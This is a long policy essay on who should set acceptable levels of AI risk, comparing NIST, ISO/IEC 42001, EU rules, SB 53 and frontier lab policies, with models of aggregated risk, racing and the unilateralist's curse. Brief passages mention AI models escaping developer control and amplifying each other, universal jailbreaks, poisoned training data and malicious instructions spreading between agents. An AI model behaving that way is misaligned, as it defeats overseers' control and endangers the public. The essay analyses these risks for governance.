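Douglas reports that the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin would leave such weighing to the people who use the science. She answers that users never see most of the judgements, because scientists make them long before anyone writes a summary. A patient, a minister or a board member who sees only that a model "passed" likewise never sees most of the judgements behind that result.

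None of this gives a standards committee the right to decide how many people may die. Requiring a 95% confidence interval is a much smaller decision than permitting 5 missed patients in 1,000, but a committee that requires one can't claim to deal only in facts. Rudner thought scientists came closer to objectivity by being precise about their value judgements than by ignoring them. A committee could follow his advice by explaining which errors its tests are designed to avoid.

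### What it means to bear a risk

NIST defines risk tolerance as the adopter's readiness "to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Bearing a risk can mean being the one who suffers if things go wrong, or only accepting that they might. An investor bears risk in both senses. A hospital that uses a triage model accepts that the model may miss some patients, but it is those patients who wait longer for care.

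The investor's situation seems to have shaped much of the vocabulary. Ziosi and colleagues describe "risk bearing capacity", a technique in an international standard on risk assessment, as the amount of risk an organisation can take without jeopardising its stability or long-term goals. This is a sensible way for a bank to limit its trading losses, but it would set the wrong kind of limit for triage. Hospital A could probably stay open despite missing the 100 patients a year that its limit permits, but some of those patients might die.

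The entry *tolerable risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, follows Guide 51 in referring to society's values and, unlike NIST's definition, mentions no organisation or objectives. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson draws a distinction that NIST's definition lacks, arguing that risks do not simply exist but are "taken, run, or imposed". He writes that it makes a moral difference whether someone hoping to earn a fortune risks their own life or another person's.

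NIST acknowledges elsewhere that residual risk directly affects the people exposed to it. But a company that took NIST's definition of tolerance literally would ask how much harm it could afford, which would let a rich company accept a great deal of harm to others.

### Consent and imposed risk

In 1969 Starr proposed judging industrial risks by comparing them with risks people already run. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* explains that he separated involuntary risks from voluntary ones, which people generally judge by their own values and experience.

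Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, held that society had reached acceptable balances between benefits and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, a technology might gain a kind of acceptance without anyone asking for consent, because people live with it, complain, and get the rules changed. This process depends on people noticing the errors and surviving them. It also doesn't show whether people consented to a risk or resigned themselves to it. Fischhoff compares a worker who chooses cheap housing beside a plant to avoid a long commute with a child who lives with the same risk because their parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

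Under Fischhoff's test, a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts this with cost-benefit analysis, which often treats a project as justified if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if the losers receive nothing. His test protects a minority from being harmed for the sake of a large total benefit, but it is hard to apply. Some technologies put everyone on the planet at risk, and it takes long interviews to find out which trade-offs a person would accept after understanding them. Fischhoff concludes that researchers can learn in general what most people would accept, and that this analysis should inform a political process but not replace it.

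Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions and asks what can override it. Requiring actual consent is too strict, because it would let any resident of a town veto everybody else's driving. Adding up risks and benefits is too lax. In his example, gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to the repairman.

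Hansson argues that drivers may endanger one another because each benefits from being allowed to drive. People may also trade different risks, as when two towns each live with a factory that supplies the other. But under such a system, one class might bear nearly all the danger and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a fairness condition, under which others may expose a person to a risk only if the system that distributes risks is equitable and leaves her better off.

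Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it does not specify who decides whether a system is equitable. Under the rule, a hospital could be justified in using a triage model without asking each patient if faster care for everyone outweighs the harm from cases the model misses and no group suffers most of that harm. Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) apply Hansson's approach to health care in *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*. They draw attention to whether advantages and risks are fairly distributed, whether people accept the risks, and how much influence people have over them.

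The rule also shows a limit of criteria that adopters write for themselves. A hospital can control its own miss rate, but whether a patient gets a fair share of the benefits also depends on how other hospitals, insurers and employers treat her. The hospital therefore can't establish by itself that the whole arrangement is fair.

### Three adopters

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. One person can have several roles, and a decision-maker who benefits without being exposed clearly calls for scrutiny. Who holds these roles differs greatly between a retailer that uses AI to order stock, a lender that uses it to assess applicants, and a developer whose model could help somebody cause mass deaths.

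| | Retailer | Lender | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The owners | The lender, and borrowers if fewer defaults make loans cheaper | The developer, its users, and perhaps everyone through better research |
| Who is harmed | Mostly the owners | Creditworthy people whom the model refuses | Anyone, including people who never use AI |
| Who consented | The owners, by investing | Applicants agreed to an assessment, but not to an error rate | Almost nobody outside the company |
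| Who can leave | The owners, by selling their shares | Applicants, if another lender will take them | Nobody |

The retailer's model might order too many winter coats and lose €2 million. The owners hope to profit and would pay for the mistake, so they can set whatever limit on losses they like. Employees could lose their jobs if the loss were large enough, but they face that risk from any bad business decision their employer makes. A standards body would be overstepping if it told the retailer how many coats it could risk.

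The lender decides on a risk that falls largely on others, and a choice that looks good in its own accounts can do more harm than good overall. Suppose a stricter cut-off would avoid 20 bad loans, saving the lender €10,000 on each, but would also refuse 400 more people who would have repaid, losing it €300 in profit on each. The lender would save €200,000, give up €120,000 and come out €80,000 ahead. If each of those 400 people has to pay €1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, they lose €400,000 in total, and the overall result is a loss of €320,000. The lender could follow ISO/IEC 42001 carefully, consider the effects on applicants and still adopt the stricter cut-off.

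The applicants chose to apply, which gives the lender some justification for accepting the risk on their behalf. Few of them will know the model's error rate, though, and a refused applicant usually can't tell a mistake from a sound decision. Applicants also need other lenders to turn to, and they lose that alternative if all lenders use the same model.

The developer's case is the hardest to justify. A person who has never used AI could die in an epidemic that a model made possible, and she could not protect herself by moving house or cancelling a subscription. The harm may also reach countries with no influence over the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that infrastructure damage a rich country could cope with might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

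The developer could reply that its model will speed up medical research and eventually benefit everyone. Hansson's rule might permit the risk if the benefits are large and widely shared. But the developer would be judging the size of the benefits and the risk, and the fairness of the exchange, while standing to profit from finding the risk acceptable.

### Law, liability, customers and boards

Defenders of deferral can point out that adopters who accept too much risk may face regulators, lawsuits, lost customers and an angry board. If these pressures worked perfectly, adopters would care about other people's losses almost as much as their own.

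Liability comes closest to doing this. If the lender had to pay €1,000 to every creditworthy applicant it refused, it would bear the risk as well as decide to accept it. Its stricter cut-off would cost it €320,000 instead of earning it €80,000, so it would drop the idea without anyone having to set a limit.

But victims can claim compensation only if they know they are victims. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to an extra 5 people in 1,000. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%, which researchers can detect, though they can't tell which 5 of the 15 patients are victims. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, which researchers can't distinguish from random variation. The three chemicals do equal harm, but only the first one's maker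 is likely to face strong claims from all 5 victims. Wrongly refused borrowers are often like the leukaemia patients, because some of them would have been refused without AI as well.

Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what the adopter owns. If a model contributed to 100,000 deaths and courts awarded $10 million for each, the bill would be $1 trillion, more than Gallagher's $730 billion valuation of OpenAI. The shareholders could lose everything, but additional deaths beyond that point would cost them nothing, and the people who died could not be compensated.

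Customers can punish an adopter only for harm they notice and care about, and the people at risk may not be customers. Applicants a lender refuses never become its borrowers, and triage models are bought by hospitals rather than patients. Boards can stop a reckless executive, and OpenAI's board could have reversed the decision to release Astra, but a board usually has to look after the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a wider purpose, though only some decisions require its approval.

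Law is a stronger check where legislators have already prohibited specific conduct. A lender that rejects applicants because they are women breaks equality law even if its risk criteria allow it. Where legislators have said only that risk must be acceptable or reasonable, a court has to work out the level, usually after the harm has occurred. NIST warns that using its framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives".

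The defence from accountability therefore works well for the retailer and partly for the lender. It largely fails for the developer, because the worst harm the developer could cause would be irreversible and too large to pay for.

### Whether silence favours going ahead

Critics also object that leaving the level open favours release in practice. By the time an organisation assesses a system, it has usually spent money on it. The product team wants to release it, and a safety officer wants to wait. The officer can cite the framework's limit if there is one. Otherwise, the team can propose a criterion that the system meets, and the officer can only say that it feels too lax. The ACLU had a related concern when it asked NIST for more guidance on whether to build a system at all.

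A framework without legal force gives no one permission to release a model. A company that can already lawfully release its model gains no new right by adopting the NIST framework. Without the framework, its safety officer might have no test results or written risk tolerance to base an argument on. Voluntary guidance may therefore slow a careless project even when it sets no limit on risk.

Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. A framework that sets no level of acceptable risk favours release more than one that sets a strict level, but it may lead to more caution than having no framework. It can also lead to too much caution. A hospital board that fears headlines about missed patients might reject a model that would have saved more people than it harmed, and nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 would prevent that decision.

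The argument for leaving the limit to adopters is weaker when following a framework brings legal or commercial advantages, such as the legal defence in Texas, the EU's presumption of conformity or customers' trust in ISO certificates. An adopter can then set a lax limit and still gain the advantage, so the framework's publisher can no longer say that the limit is purely the adopter's affair.

### Conditions for leaving the level to the adopter

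Deferral is easy to defend when the people who choose the limit also suffer the harm. Where they don't, the problems with consent and accountability suggest four conditions:

1. The adopter answers for the harm. Otherwise it will tend to set the limit as the lender did, by counting its own gains and losing sight of other people's losses.
2. The people exposed have a voice or an exit. An applicant with ten other lenders to choose from needs less say than a neighbour who can't move.
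3. The criteria are public. A patient can't object to Hospital A's limit, or prefer Hospital B because of it, if neither hospital discloses its limit.
4. Somebody independent can overrule the adopter. The other conditions give people ways to complain, but a complaint achieves little if the adopter also decides whether it is justified.

Independence matters as much as the power to overrule. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, recalled in September 2026 how US regulators designated three firms in 1975 to rate bonds for official purposes. These firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez fears that a few large AI companies will write the safety rules for everyone. He has an interest in the matter because Cohere competes with those companies, but his example shows that an outside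 judge can be as compromised as an adopter.

The conditions should be stricter when harm is severe, irreversible or hard to escape. The lender could meet them fairly easily by publishing its error rates, offering appeals to a person with no stake in the result, and compensating people it wrongly refuses. A developer whose model could cause mass deaths can't let people opt out of the risk or compensate them for the worst outcome. It would need to give the public a real say, and somebody outside the company would need the power to reject its risk limit before release. The developer would then be proposing a limit for someone else to approve, so the decision would no longer be left entirely to the developer.

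These conditions have drawbacks. Boards may write vaguer criteria if they know outsiders will read them, and approval before release can delay a useful product. The conditions also do not guarantee a wise level of risk, since the public can misjudge a risk as badly as a company can. They bear on whether the adopter is entitled to choose that level, which the argument from mandate leaves open.

Applying the conditions to the main frameworks gives mixed results. The table covers only voice, because exit depends mostly on how people encounter a system.

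| | Does the adopter answer for harm? | Do those exposed have a voice? | Are the criteria public? | Can an outsider overrule the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Only under other laws | They can give feedback | Not necessarily | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only under other laws | The adopter decides whom to consult | Not necessarily | No, an auditor can't reject a lax limit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Article 9 guarantees none | Not necessarily | Yes, but for most systems only after sale |
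| EU code of practice | Yes, through the Act's fines | The provider reports any outside influence | Only a summary, where necessary | Yes, the Commission can restrict a model |
| SB 53 | Yes for breaking its own framework, with capped penalties | No say over the level | Yes, though the law requires no probability | No, though other laws may allow a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies | Mainly to their own boards | No binding say | Yes, but mostly in words | No |

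NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 meet the conditions only when other laws or the adopter's own choices supply what they leave out. That is enough in the example of the retailer's coats, but not for a triage model in a country with weak patient rights. The EU rules are the strongest on overruling an adopter's decision, while SB 53 is stronger than they are on publication. The most consistent gap is the lack of a say for the people exposed to the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 0% for this part of its policy because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk they would accept or sought a regulator's view.

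NIST and ISO could improve their frameworks without claiming authority over society's values by asking adopters to publish their risk limits, explain who would suffer if those limits proved too lax, and record whether those people had any say in setting them.

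## What follows when every adopter sets its own threshold

When the people who set a risk limit also suffer the harm, it matters little if others set a different one. One retailer may let its AI system risk €2 million on winter coats while the shop next door allows only €200,000. If the first goes bankrupt, the second can stay in business. Informed users can also set different limits. One chess club may tolerate an AI coach that sometimes recommends illegal moves while another cancels its subscription, and neither club is affected by the other's choice.

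The two hospitals' limits are harder to justify, because their patients didn't choose them. Still, Hospital B's limit of 1 missed patient in 1,000 protects its own patients whatever Hospital A does. A strict AI developer can't protect the public in the same way. If a rival's model helps somebody start an epidemic, the strict developer's customers and neighbours are as exposed as everyone else. When harm is shared like this, limits that each seem to allow only a modest risk can together leave the public with a risk that hardly anyone would have chosen.

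### Small risks that add up

Suppose ten developers each accept a 1% chance per year that their own models will cause a catastrophe. Developer *i* avoids one with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. If the risks are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all ten avoid one, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

If ten developers each accept an independent 1% risk a year, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6% a year. Over five years it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, even though every developer stays within its limit and none has decided that 39% is acceptable. To hold the total to 1% a year, each of the ten would have to stay near 0.1%, and lower whenever another developer joined. A developer that sets its limit alone can't work out its share, because it doesn't know how much risk the others accept.

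The total is lower if the models' failures are correlated. If all ten models can fail only through one shared cause, such as a trick that defeats every developer's safeguards, they fail together, and the yearly total falls to 1%. If half of each developer's risk comes from the shared cause and half from its own mistakes, the total is 5.4%.

But correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, which is one every ten years in all these cases. It only concentrates them in fewer, worse years. That is an improvement if the harm can happen only once, as with human extinction. If each failure hurts different people, all ten groups of victims need help at the same time. Insurers have to plan for such years, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, lists possible causes, including poisoned training data, jailbreaks that work on every model, malicious instructions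 that spread from one AI agent to another, and a bug in a popular application that hits all its customers at once.

The formula can also underestimate risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that might escape their developers' control. If one such model carries a 1% risk, a second could double it, and escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

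With deliberate misuse, the total may grow more slowly, because a terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining it with another. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents such as bad medical advice, where harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with a million users gives dangerous advice, and a rival with another million relaxes its safeguards to match, about twice as many people are exposed.

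### The most tolerant developer decides

Suppose ten developers could each build the same dangerous model, and a single release would expose everybody. They agree on how risky the model is but not on how much risk to accept. Their tolerances are drawn uniformly at random from between 0 and 2%.

Suppose several developers could each release the same model, and their risk tolerances are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 2%. The average tolerance is 1%, but the model is released if even one developer finds its risk acceptable. The outcome therefore depends only on the highest tolerance, and the other developers could lower theirs to zero without changing it. For *n* developers, the expected highest tolerance is 2% × *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 1.8% when *n* is ten. If the model's risk is 1.7%, each developer has only a 15% chance of being willing to release it, but there is an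 80% chance that at least one of the ten is willing.

This assumes that the developers decide separately and that the first release causes all the harm. If each later release adds some harm, the strict developers still reduce the total by holding back.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar effect that doesn't depend on differing tolerances. In their model, *N* actors all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can start a project alone. Each estimates the project's value as *V\** + *d*, where *V\** is the true value and *d* is a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, a harmful project goes ahead with probability

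*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)ᴺ

If a project has a true value of −1 and actors' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor would wrongly start it 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism. The decision falls to whoever most overestimates the project's value. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier. Many other people could have introduced rabbits to Australia but hadn't. In 1859 Austin had a dozen or two shipped there, expecting that they "could do little harm".

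The two effects are likely to occur together, because the developer who releases first will tend to be both unusually willing to take risks and unusually optimistic about their size. The remedies differ, though. Sharing test results can correct errors in estimating the risk, but two developers who agree that it is 1.7% may still disagree about whether to accept it. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) makes a related distinction in a footnote. A self-interested actor can go wrong because its interests differ from the common good, or because it overestimates what it will gain.

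Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who can't consult one another should demand a more favourable estimate before they act. In one version of their model, the best cut-off rises from 0.54 standard deviations of the error with two actors to 1 with four. Alternatively, actors can defer to a vote or an existing institution even if they privately disagree. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could settle the safety questions together. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February. In its passage on risk tolerance, NIST doesn't advise organisations to consider how many others could take the same risk.

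In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument but thought society often manages the problem. He wrote that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. A triage model is closer to the malaria drug, at least where an authority can withdraw it, but a model that anyone can download and copy is much closer to the rabbits.

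### Measuring each release against the last

Risk can also grow when no developer is especially tolerant. Under the 10% allowance, ten models multiply the total risk by 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6, whether one company releases them all or several take turns. A risk that starts at 1% a year ends at 2.6%, though even the last and largest step adds only 0.24 percentage points. The result depends heavily on what each release is compared with.

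| Rule for each release, starting from a total risk of 1% | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| May add 10% to the current risk | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| May add 0.1 percentage points | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| May not take the total above 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first two rows assume that every release uses its full allowance and that nothing lowers the risk between releases. Better safeguards or vaccines could slow or reverse the growth.

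*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares baselines from before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers do not consistently state which kind they use. With the second kind, each model can look safe on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that using existing models as the baseline could make the total risk grow exponentially.

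By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's framework was unusual in that a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold, because an attacker without one could use the other.

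European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, under a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best of them. This stops the risk of each system from rising. Even that rule would let the total risk from AI grow, because a new model often operates alongside its rivals instead of replacing them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out a further problem. If companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models when judging how much their own would add, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies would each refuse to release a certain model if it had no competitor. Each predicts that the other will release a similar model, concludes that its own would add little risk, and releases it. Both predictions come true, but neither company would have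 released its model without predicting that the other would.

The argument that one's own contribution made little difference may not work in court. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable anyway.

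### Racing to be first

The calculations so far treat developers' tolerances as fixed, but competition can change them. Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone would let less careful ones set the pace, and OpenAI has a rule for adjusting its safeguards after a rival's release. Both respond to this competitive pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of it.

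In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

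A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team therefore gains *εse*/*µ* and loses *ε*/*n*. No team can do better by changing its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

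*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *µ* is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
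| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, more teams and more hostility increase the danger. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners. A higher *µ* lowers the risk by making skill matter more than recklessness. When *µ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

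The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that only the first AI matters, that every precaution slows a team down, and that no regulator, court or customer punishes carelessness. In practice, AI companies sell competing systems, and the one that comes second can still do well. On the other hand, the model's teams suffer a disaster as much as anyone, whereas a company may suffer only a small part of the harm it causes. The model's most useful result is that teams can end up accepting a high risk without being reckless by temperament, because each sets its own safety level and the race affects the level it chooses.

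*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a related idea on 338 people, who played in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or choose unsafe development, advance one and a half steps and get a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each further round, so nobody knew how long it would last.

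The researchers had predicted that players would behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured separately, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to make more unsafe choices when they fell behind, though the evidence was less consistent.

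These patterns need confirmation, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the harm would fall on strangers. But if companies act like these players, a rival's last move will predict a company's conduct better than the company's own written risk tolerance will.

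### Different limits along a supply chain

A triage model reaches patients only if both its provider and the hospital accept the risk, so the stricter threshold should prevail. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse reverses when anyone involved can block a project. The most pessimistic party then decides whether it goes ahead, and a good project may fail.

The hospital's veto works only if the provider and the hospital set limits on the same thing. The provider might count a miss when an urgent patient waits more than an hour, while Hospital B counts every urgent patient the model rates too low. The provider could then report 1 miss in 1,000 for a model that misses 4 in 1,000 by B's definition. The provider's figure may also come from hospitals with younger patients or more nurses than B.

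Risks can also add up across the organizations that build and use a system. Suppose the company that trained the underlying model accepts 1 error in 1,000, the firm that connects it to patient records accepts the same rate, and Hospital B accepts that rate again for nurses who wrongly override the system. If each error makes the hospital miss a patient, the total is about 3 in 1,000. Among 20,000 urgent patients, that is 60 misses instead of the 20 B meant to allow. Each party has kept to its own limit, and B will discover the problem only if it measures the combined error rate.

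According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list everything an AI system depends on or to divide responsibility where the parts meet. ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that an organisation determine its role, for example as a developer, provider or customer. With general-purpose AI, one company may fill several of these roles, and customers may retrain the model they bought. The original developer's policy may not help a hospital much either. OpenAI's framework, for example, doesn't cover strokes missed by a triage tool that runs on an OpenAI model.

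Certificates don't solve this, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only shows that a supplier manages risk against its own criteria. They may make a stricter supplier's product harder to sell. Suppose one supplier spends an extra €200,000 a year to stay below 1 miss in 1,000, while a competitor allows 5 in 1,000. If hospitals see two identical certificates, many will choose the cheaper product, which gives the stricter supplier a reason to relax its limit. Suppliers could prevent this by publishing their limits and results, as long as they used the same definition of a miss.

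### What adopters do in practice

There is little public evidence about how ordinary organisations choose their limits. *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, which Adams wrote for the British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, describes early adopters of the standard. They wanted their safeguards to match their own appetite for risk and conditions in their industry. They struggled to quantify risk, partly because they couldn't always foresee the consequences for customers or society. Some had set up risk committees, but few had established new ways to monitor their AI systems, and some monitored them only ad hoc. Adams doesn't report any organisation's limit or say how many organisations took part, so his account can't show how widely limits vary.

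More is known about the largest developers. They leave their risk tolerance implicit in their choice of safeguards, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also found, but their policies have become similar in form. Anterola and colleagues report that of the 12 policies METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all 12 had some means of accountability. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* stresses that each policy is unique. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the others.

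Two releases in April 2026 showed how much these differences can matter. In tests on a simulated corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated its model High for cybersecurity, which triggered extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic could still take precautions with its more capable model, but its policy had no cyber threshold that obliged it to. An earlier version of the policy had said that the right threshold was unclear, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

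Companies don't necessarily agree even when they word their thresholds similarly, as they do with the lower biological thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 statement that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the company's own version of the lower threshold.

The companies did converge in one respect, by allowing themselves to take account of competitors. Williams and colleagues traced the history of these clauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a reference to what other organisations do in February 2025, and OpenAI added its adjustment rule that April. Google DeepMind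 removed its most explicit sentence in September but kept some references to competitors. The timing is consistent with companies copying one another's exceptions, though they may have reached the same conclusion independently.

Market pressure could in principle also raise standards, if strict buyers and insurers push careless adopters to accept less risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which compete intensely to reach the market but rarely do so by lowering safety. Regulators require extensive tests, doctors and patients prefer proven medicines, and insurance systems add incentives. The paper considers these forces weaker in AI, where liability law is underdeveloped and customers struggle to judge how safe a product is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and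 demand for reliable systems can change the outcome.

Williams and colleagues list some commercial rewards for caution, such as customers' trust, better recruits and a head start on future regulation. The adopters Adams describes also expect suppliers to show that their AI is safe. That expectation could put real pressure on suppliers if buyers wrote maximum failure rates into their contracts. No public study appears to have measured how often buyers do this, whether insurers charge less for systems with lower tested failure rates, or whether either practice has led a supplier to tighten its limit.

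### Benefits of different limits

When adopters set different thresholds, they can learn from one another. Suppose nobody knows whether a limit of 1 or 5 misses in 1,000 is better for patients, because the stricter limit may keep out a model that shortens waiting times. If a regulator imposes the wrong limit on 100 hospitals, patients at all 100 are worse off, and researchers have no hospitals using the other limit for comparison. If 50 hospitals use each limit, half still have the wrong one, but researchers can compare the results and those hospitals can switch.

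To compare how hospitals with different risk limits perform, researchers need to know each hospital's limit and what happened to its patients. NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 don't require adopters to publish their limits, so people miss much of what they could learn from the differences.

Disagreement has also led to progress that a majority would have prevented. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group, because mavericks and dissidents often started what people now regard as important progress. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies may have been so deferential that some rashness helped. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the harms. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor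 who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm in 1983.

The examples of Semmelweis and Petrov give little support to a developer that exposes everyone to a risk its competitors have refused. Semmelweis could test his idea in one ward, and other hospitals could compare death rates before copying it. Petrov's decision helped because he held back. Armstrong makes a better case for variation by pointing out that markets depend on innovators who pursue ideas most people consider worthless. Most of those ideas fail, but the losses fall mainly on the innovators and their investors.

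Letting adopters set their own limits also helps when a common limit would be too loose, but only where a strict adopter's caution keeps somebody safe. If a regulator wrongly allowed 5 misses in 1,000, Hospital B's patients would still benefit from its own limit of 1. If a regulator wrongly allowed a 2% yearly risk of a global epidemic, a developer that kept to 0.1% would reduce its own contribution to the risk, but it couldn't protect anyone from a rival that went up to 2%.

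## Proposals to set the threshold outside the adopter

Critics of letting adopters set the threshold want someone else to have a say in it, because one cautious developer can't protect the public from a laxer rival. Some would only require adopters to explain their choice, while others would require them to ask permission.

| Proposal | Who chooses the level | Information used | Means of enforcement |
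|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing and justifying criteria | The adopter | Its own tests and estimates | Criticism, lost customers, lawsuits over false statements |
| Outside review | The adopter, after hearing the reviewer | The adopter's evidence, checked by an outsider | Publicity, unless the law gives the findings more force |
| Legal minimum | Legislators or a regulator, though adopters may be stricter | Industry practice, government analysis, independent research | Fines and orders to stop |
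| Industry body | The body's board | Common tests before release | Members' agreement, unless the state makes a pass compulsory |
| Licence | A regulator | Its own tests and whatever the company must submit | No release without approval |

### Publication and outside review

Publishing a limit places little burden on an adopter. Suppose two hospitals each published a limit on how many patients their AI model may miss. A patient in an ambulance couldn't choose between them, but a local newspaper could ask why Hospital A allows five times as many missed patients as Hospital B. Hospital A might have a good answer, for example that the model halves waiting times for everybody else. But it could also give a bad answer and keep its limit, a weakness that California's disclosure law shares.

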